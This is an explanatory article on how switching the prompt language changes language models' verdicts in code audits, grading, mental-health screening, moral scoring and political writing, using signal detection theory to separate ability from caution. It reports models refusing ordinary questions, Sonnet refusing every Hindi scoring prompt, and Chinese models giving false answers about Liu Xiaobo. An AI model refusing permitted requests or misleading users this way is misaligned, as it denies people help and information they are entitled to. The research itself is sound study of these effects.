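Switching from English to Arabic made GPT-4o much less likely to pass a requirement and Gemini much more likely, so a company can't use GPT-4o's shift to predict Gemini's. The effect also varied by type of requirement. GPT-4o passed 58.7% of the requirements about evaluation metrics in English and 14.7% in Arabic, while its verdicts on loading data were fairly stable.

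In a smaller test with GPT-4o and 20 of the tasks, Mahmood and colleagues kept the requirements in the target language and changed only the language of the judge's instructions. With Hindi requirements, the model passed 42.8% under Hindi instructions and 23.2% under English ones. With Arabic requirements, the instruction language made almost no difference (23.7% and 24.1%).

In the main experiment, GPT-4o passed nearly the same share when everything was in English as when everything was in Hindi, which doesn't show that English instructions make it stricter than Hindi ones. The low pass rate appeared when the two languages were mixed, so the mixture may matter more than either language. The test had no condition with Hindi instructions and English requirements, which a crossed design would include.

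The study reports these pass rates without checking the verdicts against correct ones. Mahmood and colleagues describe the judge with the highest pass rate as the strongest, but a judge that passed everything would score 100%. GPT-4o may have applied a stricter standard in Arabic, or it may have missed evidence that was there. Gemini may have found more evidence in Arabic or accepted weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 9.1% in both English and Chinese, but its verdicts could still have changed in opposite directions that cancelled out. Each judge assessed each project only once per language, so there is no repeat baseline (the flip rate between two runs in the same language) to compare such changes with.

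### Programs written from prompts in several languages

Researchers can check code that models write by running tests on it, which gives them a standard of correctness that a judge's pass rates don't provide. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* used 460 programming tasks in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Native speakers edited the translations, and three models attempted each task ten times per language.

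English prompts did not always give the best results. When writing Python, all three models did better with Chinese prompts than with English ones. GPT-4o mini passed the tests in 30.0% of attempts in Chinese and 23.4% in English, DeepSeek-V3 in 30.0% and 26.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31.0% and 25.1%. In Java, no prompt language was best for all three models. Claude's pass rate fell from 37.1% in English to 32.3% in Chinese and 17.9% in Hindi, and far fewer of its programs compiled when the prompts were in Hindi. But GPT-4o mini did slightly better in Hindi than in English.

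The Chinese advantage in Python was inconsistent on harder tasks, in which the models had to write a whole class (a bundle of related functions). DeepSeek did somewhat better in Chinese than in English, but the other two models did slightly worse. The ranking of languages therefore depended on the model, the programming language and the kind of task.

Earlier work had suggested that the language of a prompt affects the code a model writes. In 2024, Koyanagi and colleagues gave problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest, to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. It did at least as well in Japanese as in English, but worse in Chinese. *Analysis of the Effect of the Difference between Japanese and English Input* (Yamagishi, Sasa and Fujii, 2024) compared the security of code that ChatGPT wrote from prompts in the two languages. Other researchers compared nine code models in English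 and Chinese. The models tested in these studies are now several generations old.

Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) repeated their Copilot study on a larger scale in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*. They tested seven models in English, Japanese and Chinese on 1,144 problems from AtCoder and two other collections. The gap between the best and worst language for each collection and type of model was 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points for closed models and 3.6 to 6.6 points for open ones. The best results often came in a language that the source of the problems officially supports, so a tester who takes all the problems from one platform may mistake a feature of that platform for the model's general strength in that platform's language.

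None of this carries over directly to an audit. Writing a correct program requires a model to understand the request and solve the problem, but an audit also requires it to decide how much evidence is enough for a verdict. A change of language could affect that decision without affecting the model's understanding of the code.

### Why a hit rate cannot show what changed

A model auditing code can miss a flaw or flag sound code. The hit rate is the share of flawed files that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound files that it flags. A model that flagged every file would have a perfect hit rate but be useless, so a higher hit rate is an improvement only if the false-alarm rate doesn't rise too.

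*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve models reviewed correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, so their hit rates were almost the same. But the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. An engineer using the model with the highest rejection rate would spend much of the day investigating correct designs.

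Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights, combines the two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of caution. It assumes that each file gives the model some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed files give more on average, but the two groups overlap because some flaws are subtle and some code without flaws looks odd. The model flags every file whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

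In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is −d′/2 for sound files and +d′/2 for flawed ones, so d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between them. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint. The two rates are then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If z is the reverse of Φ, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1, then z(hits) = d′/2 − c and z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the ability, and adding them gives the threshold:

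d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A d′ of 0 means that the model flags sound files as often as flawed ones. A positive c means that it flags a file only on fairly strong evidence, and a negative c means that it flags files even on weak evidence.

### Two ways to lose nine points

Suppose an engineer has 200 flawed files and 200 clean ones. Asked in English, the model flags 80% of the flawed files and 10% of the clean ones. Asked in Chinese, it flags only 71% of the flawed files. The engineer might conclude that the model understands code less well when the prompt is in Chinese. Whether that is right depends on the clean files, and these invented figures show two possibilities:

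| | English | Chinese, if slower to flag | Chinese, if less able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed files flagged | 160 (80%) | 142 (71%) | 142 (71%) |
| Flawed files missed | 40 | 58 | 58 |
| Clean files flagged | 20 (10%) | 12 (6%) | 34 (17%) |
| All flags | 180 | 154 | 176 |
| Ability, d′ | 2.12 | 2.11 | 1.51 |
| Threshold, c | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

For English, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Their difference, d′, is 2.12, and half their sum with the sign reversed, the threshold, is 0.22. If the Chinese false-alarm rate is 6%, d′ is almost the same as in English but the threshold is higher. The model distinguishes flawed from clean files equally well but needs more evidence before it flags one. If the false-alarm rate is 17%, the threshold is almost the same but d′ is 0.61 lower, so the model is worse at telling the files apart.

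The total number of flags would mislead the engineer here. It falls from 180 to 154 when the model is just as able and only its threshold shifts, but it falls only to 176 when the model is less able, because the extra false alarms nearly replace the missed flaws. The total can therefore stay almost the same despite a serious loss of ability. The pass rates that Mahmood and colleagues report have the same weakness.

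The effect on a security team depends on how rare flaws are, and in most real code they are much rarer than in this test. Suppose the team audits 10,000 files, 100 of them flawed, and the rates stay the same. In English, the model finds 80 flaws and raises 990 false alarms. The Chinese version that is slower to flag code finds 71 flaws and raises 594 false alarms. It misses nine more flaws but spares the team 396 false alarms, or 44 for each additional missed flaw. A team checking code for a photo-sharing app might accept that trade, but one protecting a hospital's records probably would not.

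The less able version also finds 71 flaws, but raises 1,683 false alarms. The team misses nine more flaws than in English and has to investigate 693 more files that have no flaws. Only 4% of the alarms are real, compared with about 7.5% in English, so people may stop taking them seriously.

The two problems call for different responses. If only the threshold has changed, the team could ask the model in Chinese to flag files on weaker evidence. If that worked, the model would return to about 80% hits and 10% false alarms. If ability has fallen, no threshold can restore the English result. With a d′ of 1.51, raising the hit rate to 80% would push the false-alarm rate to about 25%, or some 2,500 false alarms in the 10,000 files.

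With 200 files of each kind, the engineer could probably tell the two cases apart. If the files in each language were independent samples, the standard error would be about 0.21 for the 0.61 drop in ability and about 0.12 for the 0.28 rise in threshold. A paired test on the same files can be more sensitive.

These formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among flawed files as among sound ones. If it doesn't, a pure change of threshold can look like a small change in ability. The formulas also fail when a model flags all or none of the files in a group, because z is then infinite. Testers usually add half a file to each count to avoid this, but estimates of d′ near those extremes remain unreliable.

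### How English wording moves the threshold

No published audit reports both rates in two prompt languages, but several studies report them for different English prompts. These studies are relevant to translation because translating an instruction can change its emphasis. A word for "suspicious" in one language may suggest a crime, while the closest word in another suggests only something unusual.

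In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models review identical code for vulnerabilities and varied the text around it, including the wording of the task. Hit rates and false-alarm rates moved by nearly equal amounts, while precision, the share of flags that are correct, stayed within a narrow range. The text changed how readily models flagged code without making them better at recognising flaws. In many cases, a model changed its verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual vulnerability. Counting every flag on a flawed file as a hit would credit the model for flags that were right by luck, so it is better to require that the model name the right flaw.

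The answer format can have a similar effect. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models pairs of correct and buggy programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, while a longer one also asked the model to explain and fix any problem. On one set of 164 pairs, the longer prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's hit rate from 91.5% to 94.5% and its false-alarm rate from 25.6% to 34.1%. By the formulas above, c fell from −0.36 to −0.59 while d′ barely changed (from 2.03 to 2.01), which means Gemini became more likely to reject programs in general but no better at telling buggy programs from correct ones.

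The effect was larger for GPT-4o on a second set, MBPP. Asking for an explanation reduced the share of buggy programs it accepted from 3.7% to zero, but raised the share of correct programs it rejected from 35.9% to 74.1%. A developer who looked only at the buggy programs would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in wrongly rejected programs.

However, some of the programs labelled correct had defects. Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six current models and examined the programs' labels. The code meant to verify the MBPP programs never ran its tests. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 distinct requirements, so one wrong label could count against a model several times. Farrag later found defects in another 79 programs that had passed the first check of the labels.

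Under the original scoring, the six models rejected 20.3% of programs labelled correct when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, compared with an average of 60.7% in Jin and Chen's results. With corrected labels, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs with this longer prompt and 3.7% when asked only for a verdict. They accepted 0.8% of buggy programs with the longer prompt and 1.0% with the shorter one. Based on these averages, c fell from −0.27 with the shorter prompt to −0.42 with the longer one, and d′ fell from 4.11 to 3.97. The longer prompt still made models somewhat more likely to reject code, but the original study greatly overstated how often current models reject correct programs.

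Wrong labels could even reverse the result of a language comparison. If a file labelled clean contains a real flaw, finding the flaw in one prompt language counts as a false alarm, while missing it in another counts as a correct answer. A tester should check the flagged files that were labelled clean before concluding that the model does worse in either language. Planting flaws, as Booz Allen did, provides code that is known to be flawed but doesn't prove that the rest of an application is sound.

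Some changes affect both ability and threshold. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions in each of five programming languages and removed the comments. They then altered the programs without affecting how they ran, such as by renaming variables or adding comments, and asked models whether each program was correct. These changes affected every tested model's judgements.

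GPT-4o's largest drop came from comments that described the wrong task. In Java, these comments reduced the share of correct programs it recognised from 86.5% to 59.8%. They also raised the share of incorrect programs it caught from 63.3% to 78.5%, which would look like an improvement in a test that used only incorrect programs. If a rejection counts as a flag, c fell from 0.38 to −0.27, meaning that GPT-4o rejected programs much more readily, and d′ fell from 1.44 to 1.04, meaning that it became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

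Moon and colleagues varied what the comments said, not the language they were written in. But they found that text with no effect on a program's behaviour can change a model's verdict on it, which is a reason to leave comments and variable names untranslated when translating the instruction.

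## Which other judgements change with the prompt language?

Changing the prompt language also affects how models grade answers, screen text for signs of depression, score moral topics and write about politics. Grading is the easiest to interpret, because a tester who knows the right answer can tell which language led to the mistake. Opinions about religion or foreign policy can't be checked this way, and people disagree about whether a model should give the same opinions in every language.

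### Grading answers

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* tested LLM judges on LLMBar, the same 419 comparisons that Yang and colleagues used. In each comparison, a judge picks the answer that follows a task better. GPT-4.1 mini translated the tasks and answers into Chinese, with instructions to preserve every error, because a translation that fixed the weaker answer would make the answer key wrong. Four judges then compared each pair at temperature 0, with the answers in both orders. They made 13,408 judgements in total, including those for a mixed-language version and a separate check for favouritism.

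All four judges were most accurate in English. In this table, a tie counts as half right:

| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts changed by switching to Chinese | Verdicts changed by swapping answer order in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
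| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

Switching the prompt to Chinese changed about one in seven of the judge's verdicts, but swapping the order of the two answers in English, with their wording unchanged, altered verdicts about as often. Many of these comparisons seem to be close calls that almost any change to the prompt can tip. The order swap doesn't measure pure noise, because a judge can favour whichever answer it reads first, and the study has no baseline from repeating the same prompt. The flip rate alone therefore can't show that switching to Chinese changes more verdicts than any other harmless change would.

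The fall in accuracy is better evidence of bias because it has a direction. If Chinese merely reshuffled the close calls, it would turn about as many wrong verdicts into right ones as the reverse, and accuracy would hardly move. The published percentages are enough to recover both numbers. GPT-4.1 Mini made 838 comparisons in each language, and about 118 of them changed between correct and not correct. Counting ties as wrong, it lost 52 correct verdicts overall. If b is the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right, then

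b + c = 118 and b − c = 52

so b is 85 and c is 33. The same calculation gives 78 against 40 for Claude Haiku, 63 against 28 for Gemini and 57 against 32 for DeepSeek.

If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split as uneven as GPT-4.1 Mini's would occur about twice in a million tests, and one like DeepSeek's about once in a hundred. These probabilities are somewhat too low, because each item was judged twice, once in each order, and the two verdicts are not independent. Even if the second order added no information, the loss would still be significant for three of the judges, though not for DeepSeek.

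Translation errors are the main alternative explanation. If GPT-4.1 mini accidentally improved a weaker answer or worsened a better one while translating, a judge could be marked wrong for a sensible verdict. Without the 19 items that an automatic check flagged for problems such as missing text or changed numbers, the English-Chinese flip rates were still 9.8% to 13.8%. But no bilingual reader checked the full set for changes in meaning, so translation errors may explain some of the lost accuracy.

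The study also tested whether the judges preferred English text. Each judge compared the better answer with a Chinese translation of the same answer, so the right verdict was a tie. DeepSeek called a tie 97.5% of the time and Claude Haiku, which did so least often, 82.3%. When the judges picked a winner, they chose the Chinese text more often. Claude Haiku chose it in 15.0% of comparisons and the English text in 2.6%. So the judges don't mark answers down for being in Chinese, but they are worse at telling good answers from bad ones when the whole comparison is in Chinese, a problem that a test only for favouritism towards English would have missed.

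Bilingual engineers often write in Chinese and leave the technical terms in English, so results on mixed-language text matter in practice. The AI judges were about as accurate on mixed text as on pure Chinese, but more sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the order changed 18.1% of verdicts on average, compared with 14.9% in Chinese and 12.1% in English. For Gemini, the rate more than doubled, from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in mixed text.

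Chinese is one of the best-represented languages in training data, and judges may be less consistent in others. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Fu and Liu tested five judges in 25 languages in 2025 and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

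If a judge chose each of two options half the time, a kappa of 0.3 would mean that its verdicts in two languages agreed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Agreement was lower still for languages with little training data, even when the judge had been trained for multilingual use. Like the flip rate, kappa doesn't show which language's verdict is correct or how much of the disagreement is noise.

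Some of these differences may come from the wording of the grading criteria. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of judges for Korean customer-support conversations, describes an experiment by Bagaria and colleagues in which a classifier predicted a judge's verdicts well above chance from the text of the English criteria, without seeing the answers. Criteria that contained negations tended to go with negative verdicts. When the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion, the judge often gave the same verdict. A translator who turns "the answer is complete" into "the answer omits nothing" might therefore change the pass rate, although both phrases set the same standard. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* notes that earlier multilingual studies did not control for this effect.

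### Mental health screening

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B two screening tasks in English and Chinese, translating both the instruction and the material. For a clinical tool, whether errors understate or overstate severity matters more than how many there are, because missing a serious case does more harm than double-checking a mild one.

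In one task, the models read a description of Avery, a fictional person with depression, followed by a conversation about Avery. They had to decide whether the conversation stigmatised mental illness. Each model judged every conversation 30 times per language, and the majority verdict counted. Because the temperature was 0, the 30 runs were probably almost identical and added little to a single run. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy, hit rates and precision:

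| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 46.6% | 42.8% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| Precision | 94.3% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

Both models missed more stigma in Chinese than in English. Qwen3 caught 54 stigmatising conversations only in English and 13 only in Chinese. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o, which caught 31 only in English and 16 only in Chinese, and it was only just statistically significant.

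Xu and Hu conclude that Chinese prompts make the models more cautious about flagging stigma, which would be a change of threshold. But a higher threshold alone would lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rates barely moved. If Qwen3 had recognised stigma as well with Chinese prompts as with English ones, and had only raised its threshold enough to produce its Chinese hit rate, its false-alarm rate should have been about 2%. The actual rate was 3.1%, which suggests that it also became slightly worse at recognising stigma. However, the test included only about 440 conversations without stigma, so the difference is about five false alarms, too few to tell whether Qwen3's ability changed as well as its threshold.

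In the other task, the models sorted social media posts into four levels of depression, from minimal to severe. Accuracy was poor in both languages and changed little, from 44.6% in English to 43.3% in Chinese for GPT-4o and from 44.7% to 41.7% for Qwen3. But both models underestimated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. The shift was greatest for posts whose true level was moderate or severe.

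Yet the Chinese versions were less biased by one measure, the average error. With the four levels scored from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated posts too high by an average of 0.29 in English and 0.21 in Chinese, and Qwen3 by 0.49 and 0.45. The average fell because, in Chinese, the models exaggerated mild posts less often and gave serious ones low ratings more often. The typical size of an error, ignoring its direction, was slightly larger in Chinese for both models. A tester should therefore check the average error at each level of severity as well as overall.

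Xu and Hu repeated the tasks with a different translation program. GPT-4o still rated posts too low more often in Chinese, but the split narrowed from 43 against 11 to 24 against 15. Qwen3's split was 33 against 10. These checks used fewer runs, but they suggest that part of GPT-4o's shift came from the particular translation. Removing the sentence that assigned the model a role did not weaken the pattern.

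The researchers also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes to mental illness. Scores were usually more stigmatising in Chinese. On a five-point scale about the shame of seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.33 in English and 2.86 in Chinese. But on a scale about how society treats former patients, Qwen3 scored 3.30 in both languages. The reported certainty is too high, because the significance tests treat 100 runs of each question as separate evidence, and at temperature 0 those runs are nearly identical. At temperature 1, all the differences remained except GPT-4o's on one questionnaire, which was very small at temperature 0.

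Surveys have found more stigma around mental illness in East Asia than in Western countries, and Xu and Hu suggest that a Chinese prompt elicits attitudes common in Chinese text. A model that gives more stigmatising answers might also be less likely to detect stigma in what others say. The experiment found both changes in two models, but doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Tone and moral opinions

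Researchers choose the questions in laboratory tests, and these may differ from what people actually ask. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* analysed 309,815 real conversations in which someone gave Claude a task with no single right answer, such as advising on a job offer. The sample covered three Claude models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

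A tool built on Claude marked each of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, as present or absent in Claude's side of each conversation. A statistical method then reduced the values to four axes, based on which ones tend to appear together. Each axis runs between two groups of values. Together, the axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values.

| Axis | Languages nearest each end |
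|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Arabic most deferential, English most cautious |
| Warmth to rigour | Hindi and Arabic warmest, English and Russian most rigorous |
| Depth to brevity | English towards depth, Arabic towards brevity |
| Candour to execution | Dutch towards candour, Indonesian towards execution |

Languages differed most on warmth against rigour, and on candour (being open about uncertainty and mistakes) against execution (delivering a polished, confident result).

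Simply comparing languages would have been misleading, because people use Claude for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for encouragement more often, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it answered identical requests identically. Anthropic therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, but the labels for these miss some differences between requests. For example, two requests for feedback on a business plan count as the same kind of request even if one plan is much better. The labels also come from Claude, which might judge the same degree of warmth differently in Hindi and English.

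Parallel prompts avoid the first of these problems because every language gets the same question. In an informal test in March 2026, a researcher asked two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for their value to society. The researcher used four languages and averaged 20 answers for each combination of model, language and topic. Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion and raised those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were comparatively stable.

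The larger models' scores varied more across languages than the smaller models' did, although this difference could be chance. The standard deviation of a topic's score across languages averaged 6.9 points for Opus and 6.0 for GPT-5.4, compared with 4.2 for each of the smaller models. Sonnet gave nearly every topic between 60 and 70 points, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

Averaging 20 answers removes most of the random noise, but all 20 came from one translation of the question. If an Arabic phrase for "important to society" sounds more religious than the English one, that would affect every answer. Using several wordings in each language would help.

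Researchers at China's University of Science and Technology found that several chatbots also answered a personality test noticeably differently in English and Chinese, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*. Their study in *Royal Society Open Science* covered five chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and each took the 60-question test 30 times in each language. The models date from early 2025 or before. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, question whether such tests measure anything in a language model that resembles human personality, so it is safer to read the results as changes in answers than as changes in character.

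### Politics and refusals

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) took 30 political issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They put each issue, in three framings, into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. In two languages, this made 36,000 prompts for each of four models. They preferred writing tasks to multiple-choice questionnaires such as the Political Compass because people seldom use chatbots to fill in questionnaires.

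Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the resulting texts by their stance. The shares below combine texts that were wholly and mostly on one side. They cover the issues about China:

| Model | Supportive, English prompt | Supportive, Chinese prompt | Critical, English prompt | Critical, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
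| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

All four models became more supportive in Chinese, including the two American ones. On the issues about the United States, Chinese prompts raised the share of critical texts from about 19% to 30% for both DeepSeek and Qwen3, but slightly lowered it for GPT-4o-mini and Llama. These issues include China's panda diplomacy and its cooperation with Russia against the United States, so a supportive text is not always pro-American.

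To compare the effect of language with that of a model's country of origin, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of texts with stance i under two conditions, and mᵢ is the average of the two shares, then

divergence = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two mixtures of stances are identical and grows as they separate. Averaged over the 60 issues, it was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. The difference between these averages is statistically significant but small, and the pattern varied by issue. Language mattered more on many issues about China, while the models' origin mattered more on most issues about the United States. The divergence doesn't show which mixture is more supportive or critical, so it has to be read alongside the shares of supportive and critical texts.

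The prompt language can also affect how often models refuse to answer. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, mostly in 100 separate conversations each. All the models tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese models and the rest. With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while none of the models from outside China refused more than 2.8%.

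Pan and Xu compared languages to test whether Chinese models refuse only because the Chinese text in their training data contains little about forbidden subjects. If so, the same models should answer far more freely in English. They refused somewhat less in English, which is consistent with training data playing a role, but the drop was far too small to close the gap between Chinese and other models. That gap was narrower on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese regulation, which requires companies to restrict political content, explains much of the difference, but they stress that their study is observational and doesn't prove it.

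The two studies measure different behaviour, so their findings on whether language or a model's origin matters more do not necessarily conflict. Lim and Röttger's figures on refusals agree with Pan and Xu's. On issues about China, switching to Chinese raised refusals from 0.5% to 3.7% for DeepSeek and from 1.7% to 5.3% for Qwen3. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 1.4% to 0.9%, and Llama's stayed at about 1.5%. The prompt language changed what all four models wrote on these issues, but it clearly increased refusals only in the two Chinese models. On issues about the United States, all four refused somewhat more often in Chinese, with the largest rise for Qwen3, from 0.5% to 2.8%.

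A model can also withhold information by giving an inaccurate answer, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. In Chinese, DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China.

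### Adaptation or unequal treatment?

A false statement about Liu Xiaobo is wrong in any language, but it is less clear whether Claude should be warmer in Hindi than in Russian. Anthropic offers two explanations for its results and doesn't choose between them. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or it may match its developers' intentions more closely in some languages than in others, which would give some users worse service.

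People speak differently in different languages, so there is a case for models adapting too. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which models gave more relationship-focused answers in Chinese and more individualistic ones in English. A Chinese speaker who asks how to handle a quarrel with a cousin may want advice that considers the rest of the family. The same criticism may also sound frank to a Dutch reader but hostile to an Indonesian one, who could conclude that a decent business plan is hopeless. A model might have to use different words to give both readers the same impression.

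One objection to adapting answers to the prompt language is that language is a poor guide to who is asking. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, and its speakers include secular people, Christians and emigrants. If a model answers Arabic questions about premarital sex conservatively to suit an assumed majority, it serves other Arabic speakers worse. Some of them may have turned to a chatbot because they disagree with that majority.

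Another objection is that the shifts don't always match the cultures they supposedly reflect. RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026) reports that the changes in the personality study did not match the thinking of the countries that built the models. In the informal test of moral topics, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both gave homosexuality relatively high scores when prompted in Chinese. Anyone who attributes the shifts to culture would need to check those scores against surveys of Chinese opinion. And where governments control the press, the writing in a language may not represent what its speakers think. Pan and Xu cite research that found Chinese government positions in widely used training data. A model that repeats those positions in Chinese reflects what people are allowed to publish, which can differ from what they believe.

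The mental health study shows how hard it can be to tell adaptation from error. Some research suggests that Chinese patients are more likely than Western ones to describe depression through physical complaints, so a good screening tool might read Chinese posts differently. But Xu and Hu translated their posts from ones people had written in English, so the lower ratings were mistakes even if the models applied a sound Chinese standard. The same ratings might be right for posts that Chinese speakers wrote themselves, but checking this would require a test on such posts, with labels from clinicians who work in Chinese.

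The two views call for different tests because they define error differently:

unequal treatment = answer in language A − answer in language B

failure to adapt = answer in a language − typical view of the people who speak it

Suppose speakers of language A give a topic 70 points on average, speakers of language B give it 40, and a model scores it 68 in A and 60 in B. If the model should treat both languages equally, the 8-point gap between its scores should be smaller. If it should adapt to each language's speakers, the gap should be larger, because the model is off by 2 points in A and 20 in B. Parallel prompts are enough to measure the gap. Measuring adaptation also requires surveys or native-speaking raters in each language, preferably from several countries, and material that people wrote in that language.

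A tester can often separate the substance of an answer from its tone. For the business plan, the tester could list the flaws each reply mentions and the decision it recommends, then rate its warmth separately. If the Hindi reply mentions the same flaws more gently, the difference can reasonably be defended as adaptation. But if it omits the most serious flaw, the Hindi speaker gets less information, and a friendly tone makes the omission harder to notice.

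Tests can show how answers differ, but not which differences users would accept. Anthropic proposes asking people who use Claude in each language what kinds of variation they want. Bilingual users could also read both answers to the same question and say whether they object to the difference. Only they can compare the answers directly, but people who speak only one of the languages may have different preferences.

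## Why does the language of a prompt change the answer?

A model might flag less code when prompted in Chinese for several reasons. Chinese writing on the subject may differ from English writing, a Chinese prompt may suggest a different setting, the model may read Chinese less well, or its developer may have taught it caution mainly with English examples. Several of these causes can operate at once, and they call for different remedies. A clearer prompt can specify the setting, for example, but won't improve the model's Chinese. Most of the evidence comes from politics, moral dilemmas and general knowledge, so applying it to code review requires some inference.

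### Training text

A model learns Chinese mostly from text written in Chinese. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of nine models, suggests that a prompt in a given language makes a model rely more on the evidence and framings common in the training text in that language.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough test of this idea. It reports six studies, five of them about China, of whether governments that control the press also influence language models.

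In the first study, researchers searched for government text in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They found that 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

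Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested whether five commercial models had memorised such text. The researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave the models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests that the phrases were in the training data, but it doesn't show that they affected the models' judgements.

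The third study changed the training text. The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 more Chinese documents. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third received random web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to Chinese prompts about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets of documents had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the copy trained on random pages answered that it was, while the copy trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

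This is causal evidence, because the researchers controlled what the model was trained on. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, and to some extent in English. The effect may differ in size in commercial models. The scripted articles were added near the end of Llama 2's training, when new text tends to have the most influence, whereas a company would mix them with far more material.

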